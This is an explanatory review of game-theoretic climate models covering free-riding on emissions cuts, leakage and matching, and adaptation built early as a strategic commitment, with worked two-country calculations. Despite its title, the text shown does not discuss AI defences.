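# Strategic adaptation and free-riding on emissions cuts: game-theoretic climate models and their bearing on AI defences

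## Why emissions cuts invite free-riding and adaptation does not

Countries have two main ways of dealing with climate change. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example by replacing coal plants with wind farms or protecting forests. It reduces climate damage for every country. Adaptation reduces a country's own damage without changing global emissions, through measures such as sea walls, irrigation, air-conditioning and crops that survive drought. Countries would need some adaptation even if all emissions stopped tomorrow, because carbon dioxide takes thousands of years to fall back to its pre-industrial level.

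Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists began applying it to climate treaties in the early 1990s, with models in which countries chose only how much to emit. Later models also let countries protect themselves from climate damage, and their results differ on how this affects emissions and treaties. *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change* (Breton and Sbragia, 2025) reviews this literature and puts the main models into a common notation.

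### Public and private goods

In economics, a public good, such as street lighting, is one that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. According to the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, protecting the climate has both properties, so the benefits of avoided warming reach every country, including those that paid nothing. The location of a cut also makes no difference, because emissions from one country are perfect substitutes for emissions from another (*Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, 2026). Cutting a tonne of emissions in Germany helps Chile exactly as much as cutting a tonne in Chile.

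This lets countries free-ride, which means benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts while making fewer of their own. If Germany closes its coal plants, it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Chile gets a share whether or not it closes any of its own plants.

A private good benefits only the party that pays for it. The Netherlands pays for the dikes that keep it dry, and no other country can free-ride on them. A government deciding whether to build a dike therefore has no reason to wait for its neighbours to build theirs.

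Banda (2019), in *Climate Adaptation Law*, argues that adaptation is itself a public good, since everyone in a resilient community is better off. Within a country that is surely right. A levee protects every house behind it, including those whose owners would rather not pay, so a town can easily build too little protection. The game-theoretic models set this problem aside by treating each country as a single decision-maker, so "private" in them means private to the country. This is still a simplification, since some adaptation also has effects across borders, as Breton and Sbragia note.

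### The emissions game

The basic model has N countries, which for simplicity are identical. Each chooses its emissions, e_i, and E stands for the total. The payoff of country i is

B(e_i) − D(E).

B is the benefit of the production that causes the emissions. It rises with e_i, but each further tonne adds less than the one before. D is the climate damage the country suffers. It depends on total world emissions, and each further tonne does at least as much harm as the last. In most of these models, countries choose their emissions once, although real emissions build up in the atmosphere over decades.

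Consider a country that acts alone and takes the emissions of the others as given. One more tonne brings it an extra benefit, B'(e_i), and does it extra damage, D'(E). (The prime marks the change per extra tonne.) While the benefit is larger, emitting more pays, so the country stops where the two are equal:

B'(e_i) = D'(E).

When every country has reached this point, none can do better by changing its emissions while the others' stay the same. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

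Now suppose that the countries cooperate and choose the emissions that maximise the sum of their payoffs. An extra tonne still brings B'(e_i) to the country that emits it, but the damage occurs in all N countries, and this time all of it counts:

B'(e_i) = N·D'(E).

At the cooperative optimum, the benefit from the last tonne emitted equals N times the damage it does to any one country. Because the marginal benefit B' falls as emissions rise, meeting this condition requires lower emissions than when countries act alone. The cooperative condition differs from the one for a country acting alone by (N − 1)·D'(E), the harm that a tonne does to the other countries. If the countries are identical, each one acting alone ignores half of the harm it does when there are two of them and 99% when there are a hundred.

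Real countries differ in size, and a large economy bears a larger share of the damage from its own emissions than a small one does. In *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) estimated that one ton of carbon dioxide does $226 of damage to the United States and $1,367 to the world. By these estimates, a purely self-interested United States would count about a sixth of the harm its emissions cause.

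A country can gain from deep emissions cuts even when most of the benefit goes to others. Bilal and Känzig compared domestic damage with the cost of cutting and found that it would pay the United States to decarbonize 86% of its economy even if no other country did anything, and the European Union 84%. Conventional estimates, which rest on local rather than global temperature, put domestic damage at only $22 a ton for the United States. That justified decarbonizing about 30% of its economy, most of which would pay for itself even without climate damage. The higher estimates come from the response of national output to swings in global temperature between 1960 and 2019. Their margins of error are wide, and Bilal and Känzig ask for caution in reading them. They also used the American cost curve for the European calculation.

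If the estimates hold up, free-riding is still an obstacle for the largest economies, but a smaller one than most of the literature assumes. Capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air costs more than $240 a ton, which is above the estimated damage a ton does to the United States but may well be far below the damage it does worldwide. Small economies, which have little domestic damage to avoid, may find deep cuts not worth making alone.

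Some researchers doubt that free-riding is the main obstacle to ambitious climate action. The IPCC's *International cooperation*, a chapter in a later assessment, cites evidence from Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) that conflict within countries over who bears the cost of climate policy is a bigger obstacle. The models cannot represent this conflict because each country in them has a single payoff and no internal politics.

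### An example with two countries

A small example makes the conditions concrete. Two countries each have the payoff

e_i(2 − e_i) − 0.5(E − a_i)² − 0.5a_i²,

where a_i is the country's adaptation. The first term is the benefit of emitting, the second is climate damage and the third is the cost of adaptation. Breton and Sbragia review models of this form; the choice of two countries, the weights of 0.5 and all the results are this text's own calculation. The units have no real-world meaning, except that an emission level of 1 is what a country would choose if it ignored climate damage altogether.

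Suppose first that adaptation is impossible, so a_i = 0. Each country's marginal benefit from emitting is then 2 − 2e_i, and its marginal damage is E. A country acting alone sets 2 − 2e_i = E. With two identical countries, E = 2e_i, so e_i = 0.5 and E = 1. Cooperating countries count the damage to both, so they set 2 − 2e_i = 2E, which gives e_i = 0.333 and E = 0.667.

| Situation, without adaptation | Emissions of A | Emissions of B | Total | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
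|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore climate damage | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Each acts alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both cooperate | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B keeps to the cooperative level, A does not | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.889 | 0.407 | 0.160 |

Countries that act alone still emit only half of what they would if they ignored the climate. Cooperation would raise both payoffs by a third, but the last row of the table shows why it is hard to sustain. If B holds to the cooperative level, A does better by emitting more, and B ends up worse off than if neither had cooperated. B has the same temptation, so without an enforceable bargain both return to emitting 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than they could be, and no world government exists to enforce cooperation.

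The problem grows quickly with the number of countries. With ten countries instead of two and the same payoff function, total emissions are 1.67 when each acts alone and 0.196 when all cooperate. Uncoordinated emissions are then eight and a half times the cooperative level, compared with one and a half times for two countries.

### Reaction functions and leakage

A country's reaction function gives the emissions it finds best for each level of the other countries' emissions. In the example without adaptation, country A's condition 2 − 2e_A = e_A + e_B rearranges to

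e_A = (2 − e_B)/3.

The minus sign means that A emits more when B emits less. Suppose that B, out of conviction, cuts its emissions from 0.5 to 0.2. Total emissions fall, so the next tonne does A less harm, and A raises its own emissions from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase offsets a third of B's cut. A's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.52, and B's falls to 0.04.

Leakage is a rise in one country's emissions in response to cuts by others. When damage accelerates with total emissions and countries cannot adapt, the slope of the reaction function lies between 0 and −1, so leakage cancels part of a cut but never all of it.

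In debates on climate policy, "leakage" usually refers to an effect that works through markets. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025) describe how a carbon tax in one country reduces its demand for fossil fuel, which lowers the world price of oil and gas and leads other countries to burn more. The tax also makes the country's exports more expensive, which affects trade. The simple game has no fuel prices or trade, so leakage arises in it only because, when some countries cut their emissions, the others suffer less harm from their own.

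Free-riding would occur even without leakage. If each tonne of emissions did the same damage regardless of how much had already been emitted, a country would have no reason to change its emissions when others cut theirs, so its reaction function would be flat. It would still emit too much because it would count only its own share of the harm. Leakage makes the problem worse for any country that wants to cut first.

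### Adding adaptation

With adaptation in the model, the payoff becomes

B(e_i) − D(E, a_i) − C(a_i),

where damage now falls as the country protects itself more, and C is the cost of the protection. A country goes on adding protection until the last unit saves only as much damage as it costs. Writing D_a for the change in damage per unit of adaptation, the condition is

−D_a(E, a_i) = C'(a_i).

For a given level of total emissions, the protection each country chooses does not depend on N. Countries acting alone choose the same protection as countries maximising their joint payoff, because one country's sea wall does not protect another. In the example, both choose a_i = E/2. Cooperating countries adapt less only because their total emissions are lower. This assumes that countries choose adaptation together with emissions or after them. If they adapt first, adaptation can also serve as a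 commitment to emit more later.

Emissions cuts and adaptation affect each other through the damage function. Nearly all the models assume that protection lowers the harm done by an extra tonne of emissions. The damage from one more tonne, D_E, falls as adaptation rises, so the cross-derivative D_Ea is negative. For example, a city behind a high sea wall loses less from another centimetre of sea level than a city on an open shore. The same assumption also implies that a sea wall is worth more when the sea is higher.

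Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, find the assumption very plausible for the climate. They point out that it also fits other choices between common and private protection, such as a better local police force and better locks at home. But they note that it does not always hold. For example, public spending on infrastructure can raise the value of houses and so give owners more reason to protect them against floods.

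In the two-country example, country i's marginal damage from emissions is E − a_i. At E = 1, a country without adaptation loses 1 from another unit of emissions, which equals its gain in production. With adaptation of 0.4, it loses only 0.6, so it gains by emitting a little more, although the harm to an unprotected neighbour is the same as before.

### The dispute

Adaptation lowers a country's best level of mitigation, but Bayramoglu and colleagues show why it need not make the country less interested in a treaty that requires larger cuts. A country that has protected itself gains less from lower emissions, so it cuts less. If every country has adapted, each tonne emitted also does less harm abroad. This reduces the gains from cooperation, but it also reduces the free benefit of staying out of a treaty, so more countries may be willing to join. Adaptation also lowers the overall cost of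 dealing with climate change, which ought to help. Finally, it can change the slope of the reaction functions. If adaptation affects the value of cuts strongly enough, a country may respond to cuts elsewhere by cutting more itself, which is called matching, the opposite of leakage.

Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2018) conclude that the fear that adaptation will weaken emissions cuts "may be unwarranted", since adaptation can lead to larger treaties that countries keep to voluntarily. By contrast, in Breton and Sbragia's *Adaptation to Climate Change* (2017), countries' combined costs are higher when they can use adaptation strategically, by committing to it before they set their emissions. In Borrero and Rubio's *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game* (2021), a treaty of all countries can hold together only if adaptation is extremely effective, and for reasonable parameter values they find that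 adaptation does not promote participation.

These authors mostly agree on the basic game but differ over what they add to it. They disagree about the curvature parameter, which measures how fast the harm from an extra tonne grows once countries have adjusted their protection, and which determines whether leakage or matching occurs. They also differ over the order in which countries act and what a treaty covers. Breton and Sbragia conclude from their survey that treaties that also coordinate adaptation may hold together and achieve something where treaties on emissions alone do not.

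## Models in which countries choose adaptation and emissions at the same time

Adaptation can affect both how much a country emits and how it responds when other countries cut their emissions. These effects are easy to confuse, but a country that adapts may emit more and still be readier to match cuts made elsewhere. Both effects depend on D_Ea, the effect of adaptation on the harm from an extra tonne of emissions. The sign of D_Ea determines whether the country emits more, and its size helps determine how the country responds to other countries' cuts.

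These models assume that countries choose adaptation and emissions at the same time. The result is the same if they choose adaptation afterwards, because for any given level of total emissions a country picks the same amount of adaptation in either case, and it can foresee that choice when it sets its emissions.

### Whether adaptation raises emissions

Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, found that adaptation and mitigation (emissions cuts) are generally substitutes in the economic sense, meaning that a fall in the cost of one leads to more of it and less of the other. If they were complements, it would lead to more of both. People often call the two complementary in a looser sense, which the paper accepts, that a sensible country does both, and does more of both when climate change looks worse than it had thought.

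Their basic model has a single decision-maker, who chooses total emissions E and adaptation a to maximise

B(E) − D(E, a) − δC(a).

The number δ scales the cost of adaptation. At the best choice, B'(E) = D_E and −D_a = δC'(a). To see what happens when adaptation becomes dearer, one raises δ slightly and works out how E and a must change for both conditions to keep holding:

dE/dδ = C'·D_Ea/Δ

da/dδ = −C'·(D_EE − B'')/Δ

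where Δ = (D_EE − B'')(D_aa + δC'') − (D_Ea)².

The double letters and double primes mark second derivatives. D_EE measures how fast the harm from an extra tonne grows with emissions, D_aa how fast the returns to adaptation diminish, and C'' how fast its marginal cost rises. B'' is negative because each further tonne adds less to production. Δ is positive whenever the conditions describe a true maximum. Making adaptation more expensive therefore always reduces it, and the effect on emissions has the same sign as D_Ea. Nearly all the models assume that D_Ea is negative, in which case more expensive adaptation lowers emissions and cheaper adaptation raises them.

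According to Breton and Sbragia, the result still holds when Ingham and colleagues add more countries, whether or not the countries cooperate, and when the model includes a second period and uncertainty about the damage.

In the two-country example from the previous section, each country's damage is 0.5(E − a_i)² and its adaptation cost is 0.5a_i². The table shows results for different adaptation costs. Its figures and the other worked numbers below are this report's own calculations.

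| Cost of adaptation, each country acting alone | Adaptation per country | Total emissions | Payoff per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation impossible | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| a² | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.5a² | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.444 |
| 0.25a² | 1 | 1.5 | 0.563 |
| Free | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At the standard cost, being able to adapt raises total emissions by a third. If adaptation were free, both countries would emit as though climate damage did not exist. Despite the extra emissions, both countries are better off with each step down the table. At the standard cost, cooperation would lower total emissions to 1 and adaptation to 0.5, and raise each country's payoff to 0.5. Each country would gain 0.056 from cooperating, compared with 0.083 if neither could adapt.

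The damage in these models grows smoothly. In *Mitigation, Adaptation and Cooperation in Response to Climate Disaster*, Elgersma (2024) instead studied countries that face a possible sudden disaster. Emissions cuts make the disaster less likely, and adaptation makes it less harmful. In this model too, countries that could adapt made less effort to cut emissions.

### When cuts and adaptation can rise together

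Ingham and colleagues found one exception, when the cost of adaptation depends on how much the world has cut emissions. If the sea rises slowly, each kilometre of dike may be cheaper to build, so a country that cuts emissions today may build more dikes later.

The exception requires more than a slight fall in the cost of dikes. Cutting emissions makes dikes cheaper to build, which encourages countries to build more, but it also reduces the damage that a dike can prevent. Cheaper mitigation therefore leads to more mitigation and more adaptation only if C_aE, the increase in the marginal cost of adaptation when emissions rise, is larger than the absolute value of D_Ea.

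*Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools* (Yohe and Strzepek, 2007) gives evidence that mitigation and adaptation interact, based on a study of flood risk along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. Where climate change was smooth and manageable, cutting emissions made adaptation better at keeping the risk within tolerable bounds. Where the effects of climate change varied over time, mitigation could make adaptation less productive for a while. These results are not evidence that cheaper mitigation would lead countries to adapt more.

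Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, used the theory of endogenous risk, in which people's own actions affect how likely or how severe a loss is. They too let the cost of adaptation depend on pollution. Breton and Sbragia report that adaptation and mitigation can be either complements or substitutes in this model, depending on the level of risk. Kane and Shogren also warn that policies that ignore the links between adaptation and mitigation can unintentionally undermine public programmes.

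*To mitigate or to adapt* (Buob and Stephan, 2011) presents a two-period model in which regions first choose their emissions cuts and then their adaptation. The benefits of the cuts arrive only in the second period. If the cost of adaptation does not depend on pollution, each region uses whichever measure is cheaper. If worldwide cuts lower the marginal cost of adaptation, high-income regions both cut emissions and adapt, while low-income regions only cut emissions.

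Breton and Sbragia point out that the countries in the model are identical, so the result compares a world of rich regions with a world of poor ones. It does not show what a poor country would do in a world that also contains rich ones, so it need not conflict with the view that adaptation is the priority for poor countries. The outcome also depends on initial pollution, and for some combinations of pollution and income, regions only adapt or do nothing.

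Other authors use "complements" in the everyday sense. *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013) uses a computer model of the world economy and climate to show that the best policy starts with early emissions cuts and adds large spending on adaptation a few decades later. It concludes that the two are complements because adaptation lowers the cost of mitigation but does not justify delaying it. The analysis assumes a fixed target for stabilising greenhouse gases, which leaves adaptation little room to raise emissions in the long run, so its conclusion does not conflict with that of Ingham and colleagues.

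### How a country responds to other countries' cuts

A country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere depends on the slope of its reaction function. Ebert and Welsch (2011) worked out this slope for a country that can adapt, in *Optimal response functions in global pollution problems can be upward-sloping*. The derivation below uses Breton and Sbragia's notation.

Suppose that total emissions rise slightly. The condition for the best adaptation, −D_a(E, a) = C'(a), must hold both before and after, so adaptation changes at the rate

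da/dE = −D_Ea/(D_aa + C'').

This is positive when D_Ea is negative, which means that the country protects itself more as emissions rise.

The harm from an extra tonne, D_E, now changes for two reasons. It grows at the rate D_EE because damage accelerates, and it changes by D_Ea·da/dE because the country has added protection. Together these give the curvature parameter

υ = D_EE − (D_Ea)²/(D_aa + C'').

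The country chooses its own emissions so that B'(e_i) = D_E. Write E_−i for the emissions of all the others. If these change, the country adjusts until the two sides are equal again:

B''·de_i = υ·(de_i + dE_−i).

Solving for the country's response gives the slope of its reaction function:

de_i/dE_−i = −υ/(υ − B'').

υ must exceed B'' for the country's choice to be a maximum, so the denominator is positive and the slope has the opposite sign to υ. If υ is positive, the slope lies between −1 and 0, which is leakage. If υ is negative, the slope is positive, which is matching. If υ is zero, the country does not respond.

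If a country could not adjust its protection, its υ would equal D_EE. When it can adjust, υ equals D_EE minus a term that cannot be negative, because the term's numerator is a square and its denominator is positive. Adaptation therefore lowers υ, compared with protection fixed at its current level, and so weakens leakage.

When other countries cut emissions, the country has less damage to prevent, so it reduces its protection, and each tonne of emissions then does it more harm. If this effect outweighs the usual reason for leakage, the country cuts its own emissions too. Bayramoglu and colleagues, who apply the idea to treaties, point out that the strength of D_Ea matters here, not its sign. This is because D_Ea enters υ only as a square.

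The condition for matching also follows from a country's total cost of climate change, M(E), which is the smallest sum of damage and adaptation cost it can reach at emissions E. At the best level of protection, a small change in protection has no first-order effect on this sum, so M'(E) = D_E and M''(E) = υ. Matching therefore requires M to be concave, which means that each further tonne of emissions costs the country less than the one before, once it has adjusted its protection.

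This can happen even if the growth in damage never slows at any fixed level of protection. Suppose that damage rises in a straight line with emissions, and that a country can make the line flatter by spending more on protection. At low emissions it spends little and the line is steep. As emissions grow, it spends more to flatten the line. If the country always chooses the level of protection that minimises the sum of damage and protection spending, that sum rises more and more slowly as emissions grow.

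### Leakage and matching in two examples

In the running example, D_EE, D_aa and C'' are all 1, and D_Ea is −1, so υ = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. With B'' = −2, the slope of the reaction function is −0.5/2.5, or −1/5, compared with −1/3 when countries cannot adapt. If B cuts its emissions by 0.3, A raises its own by 0.06, compared with 0.1 without adaptation. Halving the cost of adaptation changes the slope to −1/7, and free adaptation makes it zero. Cheaper adaptation therefore raises emissions and weakens leakage, but it never leads A to match B's cuts, because υ cannot fall below zero with this damage function.

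Matching arises if the benefit of emitting stays as it was but damage is (1.5 − a_i)E and the cost of adaptation is a_i². At any given level of adaptation, each extra tonne then does the same harm, so D_EE = 0. D_aa is also 0, D_Ea is −1 and C'' is 2. Hence υ = −0.5, and the slope is 0.5/1.5, or +1/3.

Acting alone, each country emits 0.5, the same as in the running example without adaptation. If B cuts its emissions from 0.5 to 0.2, A reduces its own to 0.4, whereas in the running example it raised them to 0.6. The world total therefore falls by 0.4, more than B's own cut of 0.3. A's adaptation drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the harm it suffers from a further tonne rises from 1 to 1.2. B's cut also raises its own payoff slightly, from −0.5 to −0.45. Eisenack and Kähler (2016) build a model of climate leadership on this possibility.

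| Each country acting alone | Damage 0.5(E − a)², adaptation cost 0.5a² | Damage (1.5 − a)E, adaptation cost a² |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions without adaptation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total emissions with adaptation | 1.333 | 1 |
| Payoff per country without adaptation | 0.25 | −0.313 |
| Payoff per country with adaptation | 0.444 | −0.5 |
| Slope of the reaction function without adaptation | −1/3 | 0 |
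| Slope of the reaction function with adaptation | −1/5 | +1/3 |

In the last column's example, adaptation doubles total emissions and leaves both countries worse off than if neither could adapt. Each country protects itself and emits more, and each loses more from the other's extra emissions than it gains from its own protection. Cooperating countries would emit nothing, with or without adaptation. A positive slope means that if one country cut its emissions, the other would cut too, but it does not mean that emissions are low to begin with.

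The literature's name for υ, "vulnerability", can mislead because υ measures how fast marginal harm changes, not how much harm there is. Ebert and Welsch chose the name because υ is high when a country is sensitive to pollution and has little capacity to adapt, which is how the IPCC uses the word. At total emissions of 1, the country with υ = 0.5 loses 0.25 to damage and adaptation costs, while the country with υ = −0.5 loses 1.25, even though its lower υ marks it as less vulnerable.

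### When one country gets better at adapting

*Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems* (Ebert and Welsch, 2011) examines what happens when only one of two countries becomes better at adapting, for example through improved irrigation. If the countries don't cooperate, that country emits more and total emissions rise. This holds whether the reaction functions slope down or up.

The slope determines how the other country responds. It cuts its emissions to offset part of the increase if its own curvature parameter, υ, is positive, and raises them too if υ is negative. In mixed cases, with leakage in one country and matching in the other, the response depends on the υ of the country whose protection has not changed. Matching is attractive when a neighbour cuts emissions, but it makes things worse when a neighbour emits more.

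If A's adaptation cost is halved in the running example and B's stays the same, A's emissions rise from 0.667 to 0.765 and B's fall to 0.647, so total emissions rise from 1.333 to 1.412. A's payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.612, while B's falls to 0.377, even though A's improved defences do B no direct harm.

The two countries' combined payoff rises in this example, but Ebert and Welsch show that it can also fall when countries act alone. If the countries cooperate, better adaptation in one of them always raises their combined payoff, but it still raises global emissions. Ebert and Welsch doubt that policymakers who promote such improvements know this.

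### Which kind of damage is realistic

Whether adaptation weakens leakage or turns it into matching depends on the shape of the damage function, and in many models the assumed shape allows only one answer. Three of the four studies of timing that Breton and Sbragia review write damage as a function of E − a, so that a unit of adaptation offsets a unit of emissions. If damage accelerates and the marginal cost of adaptation rises, this form always gives a positive υ, and so leakage. If damage instead rises linearly with emissions, at a rate that falls as the country adapts, the result is always matching.

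Breton and Sbragia think that a negative υ may be uncommon in practice, because it requires both that protection strongly reduces the harm from an extra tonne and that either damage accelerates little or the returns to protection diminish slowly. Ebert and Welsch likewise treat a positive υ as the standard case. They do not rule out a negative one, and Bayramoglu and colleagues point to work from the 1970s in which private responses to pollution could make its total cost concave.

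A country can match other countries' cuts even when, at every fixed level of protection, each extra unit of emissions does more damage than the last. For example, damage without protection might grow with the square of emissions, and the cost of avoiding a share of that damage with the square of the share. By this text's calculation, υ is then positive at low emissions and turns negative once the country finds it worthwhile to avoid more than a third of the damage. The country could therefore offset other countries' cuts when emissions are low and match them when emissions are high.

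This result depends on the assumption that avoiding half of a large loss costs no more than avoiding half of a small one. That seems reasonable for a flood-warning system or research into hardier wheat, whose costs depend little on how much damage they prevent. It is less plausible for irrigation, since each additional dry field needs its own water. If the cost of avoiding a given share of the damage rose in proportion to the damage, the country would always avoid the same share and υ would stay positive. So whether there is leakage or matching may depend on which kinds of protection a country uses most.

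Physical limits also affect how damage grows with warming. Once people have left a stretch of coast, further sea-level rise does little extra harm there, which makes damage concave. Damage is convex when a sea wall is about to overflow, because a few more centimetres of water can then cause a great deal of damage. Yohe and Strzepek warn that adaptation may fail if climate change is extreme, which suggests that marginal harm could rise again at high levels of warming.

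Matching can also arise over time. In Ikefuji, Magnus and Sakamoto's *Adaptation for mitigation* (2014), global pollution slows the growth of human capital (people's skills and knowledge) in a rich and a poor region. Cuts in one region can then encourage cuts in the other, and both may pollute less if the rich region helps the poor one adapt. This result depends on how pollution affects human capital and does not require the concave damage of the one-period model.

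Settling the matter would require an estimate of how marginal damage changes with emissions after countries have adjusted their protection. Estimates of total damage or adaptation costs are not enough. Large climate-economy models are a weak substitute, since *Can '1°C of climate change adaptation' replace '1°C of mitigation'?* (Klein, Watkiss and colleagues, 2012) argues that they do not account for adaptation properly. The basic model is enough to show that adaptation weakens leakage, but the case for matching rests on assumptions about damage that remain open to doubt.

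## Models in which adaptation is built before emissions are chosen

A country that chooses its sea walls at the same time as its emissions, or afterwards, builds walls to suit the emissions it expects. Once a wall is finished, the country can no longer adjust it and other countries can see it, so the wall may change what they do. Game theorists call this a commitment, meaning an action that changes a player's own later incentives and that the other players observe before they act. Prior adaptation is adaptation that a country makes irreversibly before countries choose their emissions.

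### How a sea wall shifts cuts to other countries

Suppose that country A finishes a high sea wall. The next tonne of emissions now does A less harm, so A will emit more. Country B sees the wall and expects this. If each extra tonne does more damage than the one before, higher emissions from A make each tonne B emits more harmful to B, so B cuts its emissions. A benefits from B's cuts without paying for them, so the wall is worth more to A than the flood damage it prevents.

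A could not get the same result by announcing that it would emit more. B would expect A to return to its best emissions level when the time came, and would not change its plans. The wall makes higher emissions A's best choice, so B has to plan for them.

To find out how much A builds, one solves the game backwards. In the second stage both countries choose emissions, given the protection already in place. In the first stage A chooses its protection, knowing how this will affect both countries' emissions. One more unit of adaptation changes A's payoff by

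−D_a − C' + (B' − D_E)·de_A/da_A − D_E·de_B/da_A.

The first two terms are the damage avoided and the cost of protection. The third is the effect of A's own change in emissions, which is zero because A will choose its emissions so that B' = D_E, and a small change from the best choice makes no difference to the payoff. The last term is the strategic effect. If B emits less when A builds more, de_B/da_A is negative and the term is a gain, so A keeps building past the point where the last unit of protection saves as much damage as it costs.

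In *Investment and Adaptation as Commitment Devices in Climate Politics*, Heuson, Peters and colleagues (2013) derive the same condition for a two-country model. They also show that A's emissions rise by more than B's fall, so prior adaptation raises total world emissions.

The idea that private protection can be excessive is older than the climate models. Shogren and Crocker (1991), in *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, showed that people acting alone protect themselves too much if their protection passes the harm on to someone else, as when a levee sends floodwater to the opposite bank. The problem gets worse if a more powerful party can move first. In the climate game, A's wall harms B only indirectly, through A's higher emissions.

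### The size of the effect in the example

In the running example, with damage 0.5(E − a_i)² and adaptation cost 0.5a_i², second-stage emissions are

e_A = 0.5 + 0.375a_A − 0.125a_B,

and the same with A and B exchanged. One more unit of adaptation in A raises A's emissions by 0.375 and lowers B's by 0.125. B's cut adds an eighth to the value of protection, so A's condition changes from E − a_A = a_A to 1.125(E − a_A) = a_A. A now chooses adaptation of 0.529E instead of 0.5E. The results, like the other worked figures in this section, are this text's own calculations.

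| Timing, each country acting alone | Adaptation of A | Adaptation of B | Total emissions | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose everything at once | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Only A builds first | 0.694 | 0.671 | 1.341 | 0.445 | 0.438 |
| Both build first | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 0.434 | 0.434 |

If only A builds its walls before emissions are chosen, A gains less than 0.001 and B loses about ten times as much. If both build first, each tries to shift emissions cuts to the other, neither succeeds, and both end up worse off. Most of this loss comes from the extra emissions, and very little from overspending on walls.

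The table also shows that building early is not always the best response to a neighbour who builds early. If A builds first, B gets 0.438 by keeping its protection adjustable and 0.434 by building first as well. A country that can still adjust its protection offsets a fifth of a change in the other's emissions, whereas one with fixed protection offsets a third. B therefore cuts its emissions less in response to higher emissions from A when it stays flexible, which gives A less reason to over-build.

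All these effects are small. When both countries build first, adaptation rises by 8%, emissions rise by 2% and payoffs fall by 2.4%. By comparison, losing all ability to adapt would cut each country's payoff by 44%.

The effect is larger when emissions cuts are cheap, because countries then respond more strongly to each other. If cuts cost half as much in the example, building adaptation first raises adaptation by 23% and emissions by 8%, and lowers each country's payoff by 4.4%, from 0.625 to 0.598.

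The effect also depends on how large each country is. With ten countries of the same size as the original two, building first raises adaptation from 1.43 to 1.86, since there are nine others that might cut more. If the original world is instead divided into ten equal countries, each with a tenth of the production and damage, the strategic term adds only 0.3% to the value of protection, compared with 12.5% when there are two countries. A small country's sea wall has almost no effect on world emissions, so the others have almost nothing to respond to. If prior adaptation matters as a commitment, it does so mainly for the largest emitters.

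### When the strategic term disappears or changes sign

The argument depends on B cutting its emissions when A emits more. If both countries have already fixed their protection, B's response depends on D_EE, which is how fast marginal damage rises with emissions at a given level of protection. With the straight-line damage (1.5 − a_i)E from the previous section, D_EE is zero, so B emits the same whatever A does, and A gains nothing by building first.

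If B can still adjust its protection, B matches A's emissions under this damage function, which gives A a reason to build less. By committing to adaptation of 0.357 instead of 0.5, A would emit less and lead B to emit less too. A's payoff would rise from −0.5 to −0.488 and B's to −0.427. But this commitment is hard to make credible, and harder than a commitment to overbuild, because A can always add protection later.

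### Treaties that coordinate emissions but not adaptation

Ficre Zehaie analysed how the timing of adaptation matters in a 2009 paper. According to Breton and Sbragia's survey, his model has two unequal countries that adapt before, after or at the same time as they choose their emissions. A country's adaptation affects the other's behaviour only if it comes before the emissions choice. If the countries coordinate both emissions and adaptation, timing makes no difference.

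Zehaie also examined treaties that coordinate emissions but leave adaptation to each country, as climate treaties roughly do. Breton and Sbragia report that he found the most adaptation in this case, more than when countries do not cooperate at all. Zehaie (2005) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Environmental Policy and the Properties of Environmental Damages*, that countries that cooperate make larger cuts, so a well-protected country has more cuts to shift on to its partner.

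The running example does not confirm this. Suppose A and B build first and then set the emissions that maximise the sum of their payoffs. If A adds one unit of protection, the joint optimum raises each country's emissions by one sixth of a unit, because they have the same costs of cutting emissions. A gains from its own extra emissions exactly what it loses from B's, so the strategic term is zero. The countries choose a = 0.5 and E = 1 and receive a payoff of 0.5 each, as they would if they also coordinated adaptation.

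When countries are identical, the result does not depend on the quadratic functions or on there being only two countries. Zehaie's finding also does not return if the two countries differ in their damage or in the cost of cutting emissions. In that case, whenever one country has a reason to build too much adaptation, the other has a reason to build too little.

The finding can partly hold again if the countries bargain over the treaty. Suppose they still choose the best joint emissions but divide the gain from cooperation equally, with side payments if necessary. What each receives then depends on how well each would do if the talks failed. In that case, a high wall would leave A better off and, because A would emit more, B worse off. Both countries therefore build 0.703, although emissions of 1.135 justify only 0.568. The excess is more than three times as large as when both build first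 without a treaty.

The incentive to over-build is therefore strongest under this kind of treaty, although the level of adaptation stays slightly below the 0.72 reached without one. Each country is still better off with the treaty, getting 0.473 instead of 0.434. Zehaie's thesis mentions bargaining as well as joint planning, but his explanation, that larger cuts leave more to shift, is not enough by itself. The rule for sharing the cuts must also reward the country that has protected itself.

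The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, limited emissions in rich countries but not their adaptation. Zehaie suggests that the agreed cuts may have been so small partly because rich countries have better technology for protecting themselves. This is consistent with the models, but free-riding alone would also explain small cuts.

### Clean technology as a second commitment

Besides adapting, a country can commit itself to fewer cuts by neglecting the technology that would make them cheap. Heuson and colleagues credit this idea to Buchholz and Konrad (1994), who showed that countries may invest less in such technology to shift the burden to others. Carried far enough, the argument implies that a country might refuse a better technology even if it were free.

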